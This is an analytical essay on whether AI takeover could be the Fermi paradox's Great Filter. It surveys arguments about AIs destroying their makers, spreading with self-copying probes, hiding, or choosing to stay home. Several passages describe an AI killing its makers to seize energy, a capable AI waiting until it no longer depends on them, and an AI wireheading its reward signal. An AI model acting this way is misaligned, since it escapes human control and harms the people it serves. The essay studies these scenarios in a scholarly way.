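This is the same calculation as before, except that it counts every year in which each actor could strike. The average lifetime is about 1/(E × P) years, and the median is about 0.7 times that. In Sotos's example of a million actors, a combined yearly risk of one in a thousand gives an average lifetime of 1,000 years and a median of about 700.

At that risk, ten million civilisations would dwindle to about one after 16,000 years. But nearly all of them would have to die out before they could settle other worlds. *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox* (Shkurko, 2024) discusses a proposal that technological civilisations pass through a bottleneck of 100 to 1,000 years, and suggests that it ends when they have self-sufficient colonies. At Sotos's yearly risk, 37 percent of civilisations would survive 1,000 years. The table shows the constant yearly risk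 that would leave only one in ten million.

| Years until self-sufficient colonies | Yearly risk needed | Time until half have collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 4 years |
| 200 | 8% | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| 10,000 | 0.16% | 430 years |

To fit Garrett's figure of 200 years, half of all civilisations would have to collapse within nine years of the danger's arrival. Small risks that build up slowly can't cause collapse that quickly, so an AI filter this early has to be a disaster that almost no civilisation avoids once the technology exists.

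Sotos assumes that the risk stays constant, that the actors decide independently and that the first attack always succeeds. It might well rise. About 180,000 people put their names to five or more scientific papers on genetic techniques in a recent eight-year span, and by Sotos's formula, if the million actors grew in number by 2 percent a year, the median lifetime would fall from 700 years to about 135. AI systems with the means to end civilisation would also count as actors, and people can copy software much faster than they can train biologists. (Copies of one system would tend to behave alike, though, so a million of them would not be a million independent risks.)

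Sotos argues that the danger could last for thousands of years even if no single weapon goes unanswered that long, because each defence may stop only one kind of attack. If living things are vulnerable to a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years. A defence also has to reach everyone before the attack takes hold.

Many more civilisations survive if the risk falls over time. AI might be most dangerous in its first decades, while its makers are still learning to control it. Suppose the yearly risk starts at Sotos's one in a thousand and shrinks by 1 percent each year. The risks of all future years then add up to about one in ten, and about 90 percent of civilisations never collapse. Even if the risk is 10 percent in the first year and halves every 20 years, about 5 percent survive indefinitely, which is half a million of the ten million.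 For just one to survive, a danger that lasted 50 years would have to destroy more than a quarter of the remaining civilisations every year.

The filter is weaker still if civilisations can rebuild after a collapse, as those simulated in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* often do, because each recovery gives them another attempt. A species with a 1 percent chance of passing on each attempt would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in a hundred attempts.

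### Whether the same failure would happen everywhere

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that civilisations either destroy themselves or lose their territorial instincts, and that this change must extend to every individual. Hanson dismissed their explanation, along with other social explanations, as wishful thinking. Anyone who proposes AI as the filter likewise needs to explain why it would stop nearly every civilisation.

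Competition could cause the failure in nearly every civilisation. Evolution produces rivals, and a rival who holds back a powerful technology may lose to one who doesn't. Garrett expects some nations to bend any AI rules they agree to, and expects the technology to advance faster than the rules anyway. Shkurko argues more generally that people use new management tools, including AI, to take on projects whose combined effects nobody can foresee, and then have to invent controls afterwards. Controls could lag behind in this way in any civilisation whose members want different things, where several groups can act on a large scale and nobody has complete information. It is hard to imagine a technological civilisation of many individuals without these features.

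Peaceful species may not be much of an exception. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both grew out of conflict between states, and Shkurko considers whether large space projects need such conflict to concentrate resources and keep people committed to a distant goal. If they do, species that avoid arms races might also never leave their planets, though Shkurko thinks cooperation could do the same job as conflict.

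AI systems might also be more alike than the species that build them. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, even a peaceful species biologically very different from humans could build a machine that competed with it for energy.

All of this supports the view that civilisations share a danger, but the outcome could differ between them. Shkurko points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different political systems and both did well in the early space race. A species need not have any particular form of government when its first dangerous AI appears. One species might already be politically united. Another might have members who live for a thousand years and are in no hurry, or might have had a small AI disaster early enough to frighten everyone. Shkurko also doubts that a control gap must be fatal, because societies often adapt to consequences they didn't foresee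 and sometimes benefit from them. The only evidence that the gap is always fatal is the absence of other civilisations, which is what the gap is supposed to explain.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) similarly objects to the Great Filter in general because there is no known physical or biological basis for a single effect that is almost always lethal and strikes at the same stage on virtually every habitable planet. Gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions in distant space, perhaps come closest, but they can strike at any stage and may not be lethal enough. AI fits the timing better, since only a technological civilisation can build it, but there is no comparable evidence that it would be lethal enough.

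Even a little variety among civilisations greatly weakens a proposed filter. Suppose Sotos's yearly risk of one in a thousand applies to most civilisations, but one in every thousand is a hundred times safer. After 16,000 years, about one of the ten million ordinary civilisations remains, along with some 8,500 of the ten thousand safer ones. A single civilisation's risk depends mostly on its most reckless actor, because one attack is enough, but the number of survivors across the Galaxy depends mostly on the most careful civilisations and hardly at all on the average one.

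### One unknown shared by everyone

The formula (1 − p)<sup>M</sup> assumes that p is known, but nobody knows it. Because p is the same for all civilisations, uncertainty about it has a very different effect from luck that varies independently between them.

Someone might be 99 percent sure that each civilisation has a 10 percent chance of passing the filter, but give a 1 percent chance to the idea that passing is impossible. The average of these is a pass probability of 9.9 percent. If a thousand civilisations each faced that chance independently, the probability that none passed would be about 1 in 10<sup>45</sup>. But in this example, if passing is impossible for one civilisation, it is impossible for all of them. If it is possible, at least one of the thousand almost certainly passes. The probability that none passes is therefore about 1 percent.

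A late filter can thus be a reasonable possibility even though no sensible estimate of the danger comes near 99.99999 percent. It requires a cause that is the same everywhere. If no species can control a mind much more capable than its own, that would be such a cause, because it would hold on every planet. Whether rival governments let their weapons systems start a war depends on the governments. In this respect, takeover by a superintelligence is a better candidate than automated war, though it would leave behind a machine that might itself be visible.

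The blog post *The Great Filter isn't magic either* draws an odd conclusion from this kind of uncertainty, that a study can lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe and still make it a more plausible Great Filter. The post starts with an arbitrary 10 percent risk of nuclear war and imagines two new studies. One lowers the figure to 5 percent after finding that earlier estimates missed important facts, and the other uses excellent data to raise it to 20 percent. Both figures are far below what a filter requires, but the first study leaves a greater chance that the true risk is enormous, because it shows that the experts can be badly wrong. The post therefore recommends that anyone worried about a late filter look at poorly understood risks, such as biotechnology, before well-measured ones, such as asteroids. It says in passing that AI is not a Great Filter, but the risk from AI is also poorly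 understood, so by this reasoning AI is a better candidate than asteroids, though that doesn't make it a likely one.

### The 5,000-year limit

The upper limit of about 5,000 years that Rahvar and Rouhani put on the lifetime of civilisations rests on a short version of the Drake equation:

N = N<sub>EH</sub> × f × L / L<sub>s</sub>

Rahvar and Rouhani take N<sub>EH</sub>, the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy, to be about a million. They assume that every such planet produces a technological civilisation exactly once, so f, the fraction that do, is 1. L<sub>s</sub>, the time for which a planet can support life, is about 5 billion years. These values give N = L/5,000. Since humanity knows of no civilisation but its own, they require N to be no more than one, which means L is 5,000 years or less.

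The limit depends on each of these choices. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, which would put the limit between 50,000 and 500 years. If only one planet in a hundred produces a civilisation, it rises to 500,000 years. The limit also assumes an average of one civilisation, but other averages are possible. If lifetimes were 15,000 years, there would still be a 5 percent chance of finding no other civilisation at a given moment. Rahvar and Rouhani say that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years fit the silence, because civilisations might exist at the same time without lasting long enough to find each other.

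L is also an average, so some civilisations could last much longer than L. On these assumptions a new civilisation appears every 5,000 years, or 200,000 in a billion years. If just one of them lasted the whole billion years, it would by itself add 5,000 years to the average, which is all the limit allows. The pass probability can therefore be no more than about one in 200,000, however briefly the typical civilisation lives. Rahvar and Rouhani's limit is not evidence about what ends the others, whether AI or anything else.

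Requiring N to be no more than one also assumes that humanity would know about any other civilisation in the Galaxy. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, drop that assumption. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age", when it can send and receive signals. Humanity has been listening for about 65 years, so it detects a planet only if the planet is close enough and its signals arrive within those years. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance that humanity would have received a signal by now is below 42 percent. If life typically takes as long to reach its Space Age as it did on Earth, the median is below 6 percent.

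On those figures, radio silence is roughly what we should expect, and it does little to constrain how long civilisations last. But the model considers only signals from home planets. Self-copying probes would eventually come within range of us wherever in the Galaxy they started, so their absence, unlike radio silence, implies that nearly all civilisations fail.

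## Would an AI that outlived its makers spread and be seen?

The main objection to superintelligence as a Great Filter is that, after wiping out its makers, an AI could send self-copying probes to other stars as easily as they could have, and probably more easily. Astronomers would then have to explain why no AI has arrived, instead of why no aliens have. The objection concerns expanding AI, meaning AI that outlives or displaces its makers and spreads to other stars.

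### Why an AI takeover counts as passing the filter

Katja Grace was among the first to raise the objection, in the blog post *SIA says AI is no big threat*. (SIA, the self-indication assumption, is a rule for reasoning from the fact that one exists, but the objection doesn't depend on it.) Grace supposes that an AI on Earth escapes human control and rearranges the reachable universe to suit its goals. The Sun would then be a star that had passed the entire Great Filter, even if humanity were extinct, because a hostile AI would be just as visible from afar. If another civilisation near enough had built such an AI first, this part of the universe would already look different. So if humanity is going to build one, the whole filter lies in the past.

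Robin Hanson credited Grace with the point in November 2010, in *Beware Future Filters*. He asked what could go terribly wrong in the future when nothing similar has gone wrong before on a smaller scale. Hanson rejected "unfriendly AI", the answer many people would give, because "we'd see the paperclips out there", referring to a thought experiment in which an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips. By the same reasoning, he ruled out descendants whose values drift away from ours and fast-spreading "grey goo", runaway nanomachines that copy themselves using whatever they touch.

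The best-known version is Gregory Lewis's post on the forum LessWrong, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is unfriendly AI). Lewis says that a victorious AI should count as "expanding, lasting life", so the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect expanding AI to be the main danger there. A commenter from the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, replied that people there had always thought unfriendly AI made the silence harder to explain.

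Neither Grace nor Lewis sets out the premises one by one, but the objection needs four:

1. The AI keeps working towards some goal for long enough to reach other stars.
2. More matter and energy would help with that goal, even after the AI has used what its home system offers.
3. Interstellar travel is cheap for something with its abilities.
4. Its activities change stars or planets in ways that astronomers would notice.

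The objection holds even if these premises are true of only a small fraction of AIs. On Garrett's optimistic figures, ten million civilisations arise in the Galaxy over a billion years. Suppose every one of them builds an AI that destroys it, and 99 percent of those AIs break down or stay at home. That leaves 100,000 expanding AIs, any one of which could fill the Galaxy. A defender of the AI filter therefore has to explain both why AI destroys nearly every civilisation and why almost none of those AIs then spread.

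Denying the third premise is the easiest way out, but it makes AI unnecessary as an explanation. One commenter on Lewis's post suggested that the smallest industry able to sustain itself away from a living planet may be too big to fit in a starship. If so, nobody travels between stars, with or without an AI disaster. Others find it hard to believe that such travel is impossible. In the discussion of *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another forum post that raises the problem of visible AI, one contributor thought that nuclear rockets might reach a few thousand kilometres a second, or about a hundredth of the speed of light. Even probes that slow would have had ample time to spread across the Galaxy.

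A reply to *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014) argues for more caution about calling anything impossible. If there is a Great Filter, something surprising happens somewhere along the path, so assumptions that would be fine in an ordinary forecast need much better support here, including the assumption that an AI could easily colonise the universe. Even the possibility that astronomers have misunderstood what they see deserves some weight. That is fair, but it makes every surprising explanation more plausible, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

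### AIs that fail along with their makers

An AI that was destroyed along with its makers would not spread, so the fact that we don't see it needs no further explanation. A war between automated armies could destroy both, as in Garrett's first route to collapse. To explain the Great Filter, though, such wars would have to destroy every AI system and every group of survivors capable of starting again, in virtually every civilisation.

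A stranger possibility is that an AI defeats its makers and then breaks down. Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a short pseudonymous LessWrong post, lists some ways this could happen. An AI's goals might contradict each other, or change whenever it examined them. It might also learn that the things its goals refer to don't exist, and not know what to do next. Most systems with such faults would crash without hurting anyone. But developers would keep trying to fix them, and might build one that was stable enough to become very powerful but too unstable to avoid destroying both its civilisation and itself. Raiden cites humans as evidence that a seriously flawed mind can gain a lot of power.

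This idea is attractive because it doesn't depend on how a civilisation behaves. Many species might never threaten each other with nuclear weapons, but any of them could mishandle AI.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes, answered that an AI might release probes before it crashed. The probes could be simple devices with a fixed design. They would have no deep questions to trip over and would go on copying themselves after their maker was gone. If many AIs have crashed, surely one of them did this first. Raiden offered three ways out:

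- An AI might lead the expansion itself and have no need for separate probes.
- It might reach destructive technologies long before it could build a probe, and grow less stable with each change it made to itself.
- Any probe clever enough to colonise other systems might be clever enough to go mad in the same way.

Turchin was not persuaded that 100,000 AIs would all fall into the same trap in time. Raiden said it wouldn't be very surprising if none of them got a probe away. That outcome has at least an even chance only if each AI's chance of launching a successful probe is about one in 140,000 or less. Turchin also thought that some of the makers would probably outlive both the takeover and the crash, and could then travel to the stars without AI. Even machines unable to cross interstellar space might drift from comet to comet and, by Turchin's rough guess, spread through the whole Galaxy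 in a billion years.

Raiden's second answer is the most promising, because a weapon that kills everyone may well be easier to build than a probe that can copy itself. But an AI that can do without people has to run mines, power stations and chip factories on its own, and a machine with those skills is already close to being able to build a self-copying probe. The answer therefore works only if the AI kills its makers while it still depends on them. A capable AI with any interest in its own survival would wait, so nearly every time the AI would have to be strong enough to exterminate a civilisation and foolish enough to do it too soon.

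More recently, a commenter on *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* suggested a possible source of such foolishness. Perhaps every civilisation first builds something like a large language model, which copies its makers' skills well enough to destroy them but still makes things up now and then, especially in unfamiliar situations. Eventually one of these errors destroys the AI. The commenter called this pure speculation, and the reply was that the AIs would have to die or stay put every time.

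The economist James Miller doubted that AI could be the trap, because so many people already fear it. A civilisation that fears a technology may decide not to build it. Miller thought a better filter would be something harmless-looking that nearly every industrial species does, such as building a radio, if some quirk of physics made radios destroy planets. Raiden replied that AI could still fit this description if a long and convincing proof that a certain design was safe contained a flaw that hardly anyone could find.

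### Goals that need nothing from other stars

An AI could achieve some goals without leaving its home planetary system. A commenter on Lewis's post gave the example of "wireheading", in which an AI takes control of its reward signal and sets it to the maximum. Such an AI might have no reason to expand to other systems, and astronomers would see no sign of it.

But the usual argument that AI would kill its makers, which Bailey also makes, relies on the instrumental convergence thesis. If that thesis implies that almost every AI would take its makers' energy, it should also imply that almost every AI would take the energy of the next star, which has no owner to defend it. A version weak enough to allow AIs to stay at home would give much less reason to expect them to kill anybody.

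A few cases fall between the two. A wireheading AI might kill its makers only because they could switch it off, though it might also worry about the death of its star or about rivals elsewhere, and both are reasons to travel. A better example is perhaps an AI told to produce as much of something as possible by the end of the year. It would have reason to seize everything it could reach by then and no reason to do anything afterwards. These cases are coherent, but different makers would give their AIs different goals, and some of those goals would be open-ended. The same objection applies to the idea that surviving AIs would decide for their own reasons not to leave.

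### Tools that stop when their users are gone

Perhaps machines never have goals of their own. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, combines this idea with a filter in which nobody kills anyone. Darren Dougan works at the Big Questions Institute in Sydney, and the paper is a preprint. It proposes that intelligent species die out because they stop having enough children, for four reasons:

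1. A species at the top of its food chain loses few young to predators and evolves to have fewer of them.
2. Medicine keeps most of the remaining young alive.
3. Contraception lets adults choose how many to have.
4. As life gets better, children have to compete with work, leisure and travel.

On Earth, the average number of children per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a steady population needs about 2.1. Dougan projects that if the average settles at 1.35, the world's population will fall to 10 million around 2550 and to 10,000 around 3000. If it settles at 0.6, which Dougan gives as South Korea's present rate, the population will fall to 10,000 in 2434.

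Dougan expects machines and AI to take over the work as people become scarce, so the Fermi paradox becomes the question of why we don't see machines colonising the Galaxy. Dougan proposes that machines never become conscious. They remain tools, and they stop operating when the last human dies because nobody needs them any more.

The first half of this has some merit, since a system with no goals of its own would go nowhere unless somebody sent it. But somebody could send it, and Tipler's probe doesn't have to be conscious to follow a program. A tool with its own power supply also doesn't stop when its owner dies. In Dougan's milder projection, there are still 10 million people more than five centuries from now, about as many as live in Sweden today, and they have far better machines than ours. One of those people could launch a self-copying probe that would still be working long after they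 were all gone.

Dougan also takes the empty sky as evidence that machines don't become conscious, and then uses their lack of consciousness to explain the empty sky. This is circular, because the sky would be just as empty if nobody else had ever existed.

Another problem with the depopulation argument is that a minority can keep growing while the average birth rate falls. If a community of a million people kept growing by 1 percent a year, it would number a billion after about 700 years, whatever everyone else did. Dougan considers a recovery in birth rates possible but sees no evidence for one, and notes that no advanced economy has yet reversed the decline. But this evidence covers only a few decades in one species. For depopulation to be the filter, every subgroup of nearly every species would have to shrink in the same way without recovering.

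### An AI that hides, or arrives without warning

The fourth premise, that astronomers would notice an expanding AI, fails if the AI hides. Another commenter on Lewis's post imagines that the first lasting civilisation in the Galaxy buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet and destroys any newcomer that is able and inclined to remake the Galaxy. Turchin suggests a predatory AI that broadcasts a message to ruin each new AI that reads it. The message is too complicated for anyone but another AI to read. In both stories a single cause acts everywhere, so neither requires millions of civilisations to make the same mistake independently. But no observation supports either story, and both require an AI that has kept control for millions or billions of years without leaving a trace. The buried outposts must also have let humanity get as far as launching spacecraft and building AI.

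An AI might also spread so fast that we couldn't see it coming. When a front moves at nearly the speed of light, the light from its starting point arrives only slightly ahead of it. If the AI started *d* light years away and spreads at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the warning in years is

*d*/*v* − *d*

Observers also don't survive the front's arrival, or never evolve in a place it has already reached, so anyone able to look for an expanding AI must be somewhere it hasn't reached yet. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the AI itself would still be on its way to us from a fraction 1 − *v*<sup>3</sup> of the places from which its light could have reached us by now, where *v* is the front's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

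| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Warning of an AI from 100,000 light years away | Share of visible starting points from which the AI would not have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900,000 years | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 27% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 3% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 0.3% |

An empty sky is thus good evidence against AIs that spread at a tenth of the speed of light, because we could see nearly all of them before they reached us, but poor evidence against AIs that spread at 0.999 of the speed of light. A commenter on Lewis's post used the higher speed to argue that we can learn almost nothing from the silence. If a civilisation builds its superintelligence within 200 years of becoming detectable, and the AI follows close behind its own light, a young civilisation elsewhere would be very lucky to see either the builders or their AI.

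A solid object may not be able to travel that fast. The commenter noted that particle accelerators already reach higher speeds, but only with single particles. Bringing one gram to 0.999 of the speed of light takes about 530 million kilowatt-hours, which a superintelligence could presumably supply. The harder problems are surviving collisions with interstellar gas and dust, and stopping at the destination. One participant proposed braking against a planet's magnetic field, but another replied that such a field pushes a charged object sideways without slowing it down.

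*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) goes further and proposes an AI that travels faster than light. Nobody could see such an AI coming, so everyone who looked would find an empty sky. The argument is very speculative, as the post acknowledges, because it rejects a basic result of modern physics to solve a puzzle that has several solutions with less drastic assumptions.

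Fast expansion would also make humanity's late appearance odd if civilisations were common. They would have filled most of space early on, so most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived long ago, while there was still room. Turchin made this point in the discussion of Raiden's post. He at first thought that humanity might be early, but then found an estimate that 95 percent of the stars that will ever form already exist.

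### The grabby aliens model

Humanity appeared after most stars had formed, but nearly all of the time in which planets could be habitable still lies ahead, because small stars can shine for trillions of years. Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson built a model on this fact in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). If intelligent life has to get through several hard steps, the chance that it has done so rises steeply with time, and planets around long-lived stars have far more time than Earth has had. More than 99 percent of advanced life should then appear after today, so humanity's early appearance needs an explanation.

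Their answer is that later arrivals will find no room. Some civilisations, which they call "loud" or "grabby", expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they take over, and prevent anyone else from evolving there. A civilisation like humanity's can appear only in a region that nobody has reached. The model has three parameters, and Hanson and the co-authors estimate each from something we can observe:

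- The number of hard steps sets how steeply the appearance of grabby civilisations rises with time, and the history of life on Earth gives a rough value for it.
- Humanity's own date of arrival indicates how often grabby civilisations appear, on the assumption that we are a typical case.
- The absence of any visibly altered region in our sky suggests that they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because we would probably have seen slower ones.

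With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, and humanity or its descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The model applies equally to living creatures and machines. Some of the expanding civilisations could be AIs that killed their makers, so many such AIs could exist even though we have never seen one.

The model answers part of Grace and Lewis's objection. They treat the lack of visible AIs as evidence that there are none, but in the model it shows only that none has reached us. This still doesn't make AI the Great Filter. Each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so on average at most one starts per 100,000 galaxies. At Garrett's optimistic rate, that many galaxies produce a trillion civilisations in a billion years. About one of them, or its AI, would expand, and something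 else would have to stop the rest.

Hanson and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion about civilisations that never expand. If grabby civilisations develop out of quiet ones, we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand quiet civilisations become grabby. A Galaxy full of civilisations that fell to their own AIs therefore fits the model only if hardly any of those AIs expanded.

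The model also depends heavily on the claim that humanity is early. Our timing is much less surprising if small, long-lived stars are poor places for intelligence. A contributor to the discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* noted that humanity would look less unusual if planets around such stars had less habitable space, or if life on them ran more slowly. If most civilisations need a star like the Sun, humanity is not unusually early, and there is little reason to believe that grabby civilisations hold half the universe.

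### AI disasters that could still be part of the filter

After removing everything that would be visible, Hanson was left with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, sudden and extreme climate change, slow-spreading grey goo, hostile aliens, and a totalitarian government that ends growth. AI is not listed as a separate cause, but it could make several of these more likely. It might help to start a nuclear war or design a pandemic, and then disappear with the civilisation that built it.

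Hanson also asked whether such disasters would be final, since they would have to prevent other primates, or other mammals, from evolving intelligence again. On Earth, human-level intelligence appeared soon after brains reached human size, which suggests to Hanson that this step was not very hard. Like the collapses that Bostrom describes, a war that killed every human but spared the apes might only delay expansion. An AI-assisted disaster is therefore a good candidate for the Great Filter only if it does lasting damage to complex life as well as to the people who caused it.

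A superintelligence can be part of the filter if it kills its makers before it can survive without them. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but a mistake with very particular timing would have to happen on nearly every planet. An AI that can survive without its makers and has goals that call for more resources will expand, so it can't be the filter, however dangerous it is to the species that builds it. Lewis allows for a universe in which intelligent life almost never arises and AI kills nine in ten of the few civilisations that do arise. The silence would then be explained by biology.

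## AI decision-makers that see no reason to expand

A civilisation might live comfortably with AI but never leave its home system, because it hands its long-term planning to AI and the AI finds no good reason to travel. The civilisation survives in this version of the filter, and there is no expanding AI to look for because the machines stay home too.

### From passengers to planners

Rudolf Albrecht described part of this in 1988, in a book chapter based on a paper for a European Space Agency workshop. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev's preprint of June 2026, Albrecht treated technology as a continuation of evolution that lets people learn about their surroundings without waiting for their genes to change. But technological knowledge can outgrow what any one person can understand or control. Albrecht expected computers and AI to become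 central to space expansion, and saw a risk that humans would end up as passengers in systems they had built. He also argued that the technology needed to conquer space could change people's reasons for going, so the conquest would not simply repeat the story of the conquistadores or the American frontier.

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov offered a related argument as an answer to the Fermi paradox, in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. As Ivliev describes it, the argument has three steps:

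1. A civilisation's largest decisions become too complex for people to control, so they delegate more and more of them to AI.
2. The AI makes those decisions more rational.
3. If the motives for spreading across the Galaxy are mainly prestige, romance and the like, a rational decision-maker drops the project.

The history of spaceflight gives the third step some support. A planner interested only in practical returns would have kept the weather and navigation satellites and cancelled Apollo.

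Popov's idea also offers a reply to Hart, who objected that staying at home explains nothing unless every species makes that choice throughout its history. Cultures differ and change, but AIs that reason soundly from the same facts should reach the same answer on every planet, and an AI could keep to a policy for much longer than any culture has. This reply works only if the facts are enough to determine whether to expand.

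### Ivliev's case for quiet probes

Ivliev agrees that a rational AI would have no use for flags and empires, but argues that it would still send out small probes. This applies to civilisations with "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning industry and computing beyond the home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little help. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from reaching this stage. Such a civilisation could use the probes as backups against a local catastrophe, or to study planets with life up close. The probes could hibernate for millennia, and it would not matter much if many of them failed.

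The energy of a 10-kilogram probe at 1 percent of the speed of light, or 3 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres per second, is

½ × 10 × (3 × 10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>2</sup> = 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules

Ivliev compares this with a few hours' output from a square kilometre of solar collectors in space. Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1.4 kilowatts per square metre, so perfect collectors covering that area would need about nine hours and realistic ones a day or two. The figure also excludes the energy that the engine or laser wastes and the energy needed to brake at the destination. But even a launch that took a thousand times as much energy would use less than a thousandth of the electricity humanity generates in a year.

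At 1% of the speed of light, a probe covers 100 light years in 10,000 years and the width of the Galaxy in ten million, not counting stops. Ivliev estimates that there are about 10,000 target systems within 100 light years, so a 10,000-year programme of one launch a year would reach them all. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

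Ivliev calls this bounded growth, because the launching civilisation could still shut down each machine. But a command takes 50,000 years to reach a machine 50,000 light years away. So the civilisation would have to build in the limit from the start, and every copy would have to inherit it intact.

Since nobody has found such probes, Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation within reach of the Solar System ever crossed the threshold. The filter would then come before AI-run space industry, and AI's supposed lack of interest in the stars would not contribute to it. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Ivliev also predicts that the probes would be small, mostly inactive and hard to notice, and hardly anyone has looked for them. Ivliev accepts that they may be here undetected, but thinks it simpler that they never came.

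### When a backup is worth sending

Ivliev sums up the case for sending backups in one condition:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation with no backup elsewhere, V is the value it places on its survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget. Because c is so small, Ivliev argues, almost any risk is enough to justify them. (V and c need a common unit before anyone can compare them, so V has to be measured in energy budgets too.)

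A bigger problem is that pV is the whole expected loss, and a backup removes only part of it. Suppose that r is the chance that a backup survives the catastrophe and restores what was lost, and q is the chance that the probes themselves bring about an equally bad disaster. The condition becomes

(rp − q)V > c

When c is close to zero, this simplifies to rp > q. The value of survival and the cost of the probes both drop out, though the low cost was Ivliev's main reason for expecting an AI to approve. If p is 10 percent and a backup has a 1 percent chance of working, the programme reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so it is worth having only if the chance that it ends in disaster is below 0.1 percent.

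The value of r might be small because the backup may have to wait thousands of years and then start an industry from bare rock. It also has to escape whatever destroyed the original, and Ivliev's list of possible catastrophes includes failures of AI, which a probe run by a copy of the same AI might share. As for q, Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that self-copying probes could spread through the Galaxy like an infection. A distant outpost might also turn into a rival that nobody at home could correct. Ivliev would limit the copying or use probes that can't copy themselves. Either choice would make the probes safer but less able to rebuild anything.

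Nobody can estimate r or q, so we can't use the corrected condition to predict what an AI would decide. But under that condition, an AI could have a better reason to refuse to expand than a lack of romance. Ivliev argues that a civilisation would turn inward completely only if it faced no local risk or didn't care about its long-term future. A cautious AI that cared a great deal about the future might also refuse, if it thought q was larger than rp.

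A civilisation that only wanted backups also wouldn't need to send probes very far. If each backup has an even chance of surviving a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of twenty backups is about one in a million. The twenty stars nearest the Sun are all within about 12 light years, so a civilisation on the far side of the Galaxy could protect itself this well without coming near us. Curiosity is a better reason to visit Earth, because its atmosphere has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for more than two billion years.

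How heavily the AI discounts the future could matter more than any of this. Governments usually value future benefits less than present ones. At a discount rate of only 1 percent a year, the benefit of a probe that reaches the nearest star after about 420 years is worth 1.5 percent of its full value. A benefit 10,000 years away is worth about 10<sup>−44</sup> of its full value. An AI that applied the discounting rules used for dams and railways would rarely approve a starship. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, reply that mature civilisations have removed most of the dangers that make impatience sensible. They add that civilisations with high discount rates may never attempt such long projects, so more patient civilisations would be the ones to settle the Galaxy.

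### Turning inward

An AI might also stay at home because it can think better there. In 2012 John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, which Ivliev summarises as the idea that advanced civilisations move towards dense, efficient computation instead of spreading outwards. Dense computers have shorter communication delays, since signals cannot travel faster than light. A signal at that speed crosses a computer the size of the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second, but takes over four years to reach the nearest star.

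How much distance matters depends on what the computation is for. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation which mainly values happy lives can produce them in separate places that never communicate. If all its parts need to share the same information, distance slows it down badly.

Ivliev argues that a civilisation can devote nearly all its resources to computation at home and still expand by using a tiny fraction for probes. Even a civilisation that only computes at home needs fuel, since a star like the Sun will fade in several billion years.

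### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations are dormant until the universe is cold enough for cheap computation. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. It relies on Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy that a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit of information when its surroundings are at temperature T:

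E = kT ln 2

The constant k converts temperature into energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to correct errors and clear memory. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years its temperature will fall below 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees, after which further cooling brings no benefit, and a joule will be enough for 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures as today. It might be more practical to wait only 270 billion years, until the temperature reaches a hundred-millionth of a degree, which would still increase the number of erasures per joule by a factor of about 300 million.

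Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation expands to secure materials before it goes dormant, so planning to wait is not a reason to stay at home. They say civilisations that waited at home might be common, but impatient ones could still exist, and we could see them.

They also expect dormant civilisations to prevent waste. Starlight is a minor loss, because a star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass in its lifetime. Black holes lock up more matter, so a dormant civilisation might prevent them by stopping stars of more than about 25 solar masses from forming, but astronomers see many such stars.

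In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) also question the physics, arguing that the temperature of space determines the energy needed to erase a bit only if the computer has to release its heat into space. Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the memory and into something else. Today's universe is full of things that can take more disorder, because they are not yet in equilibrium with each other. For example, heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can drive an engine that clears the memory and leaves the disorder in the cold body. Using up one bit of order in this way erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space.

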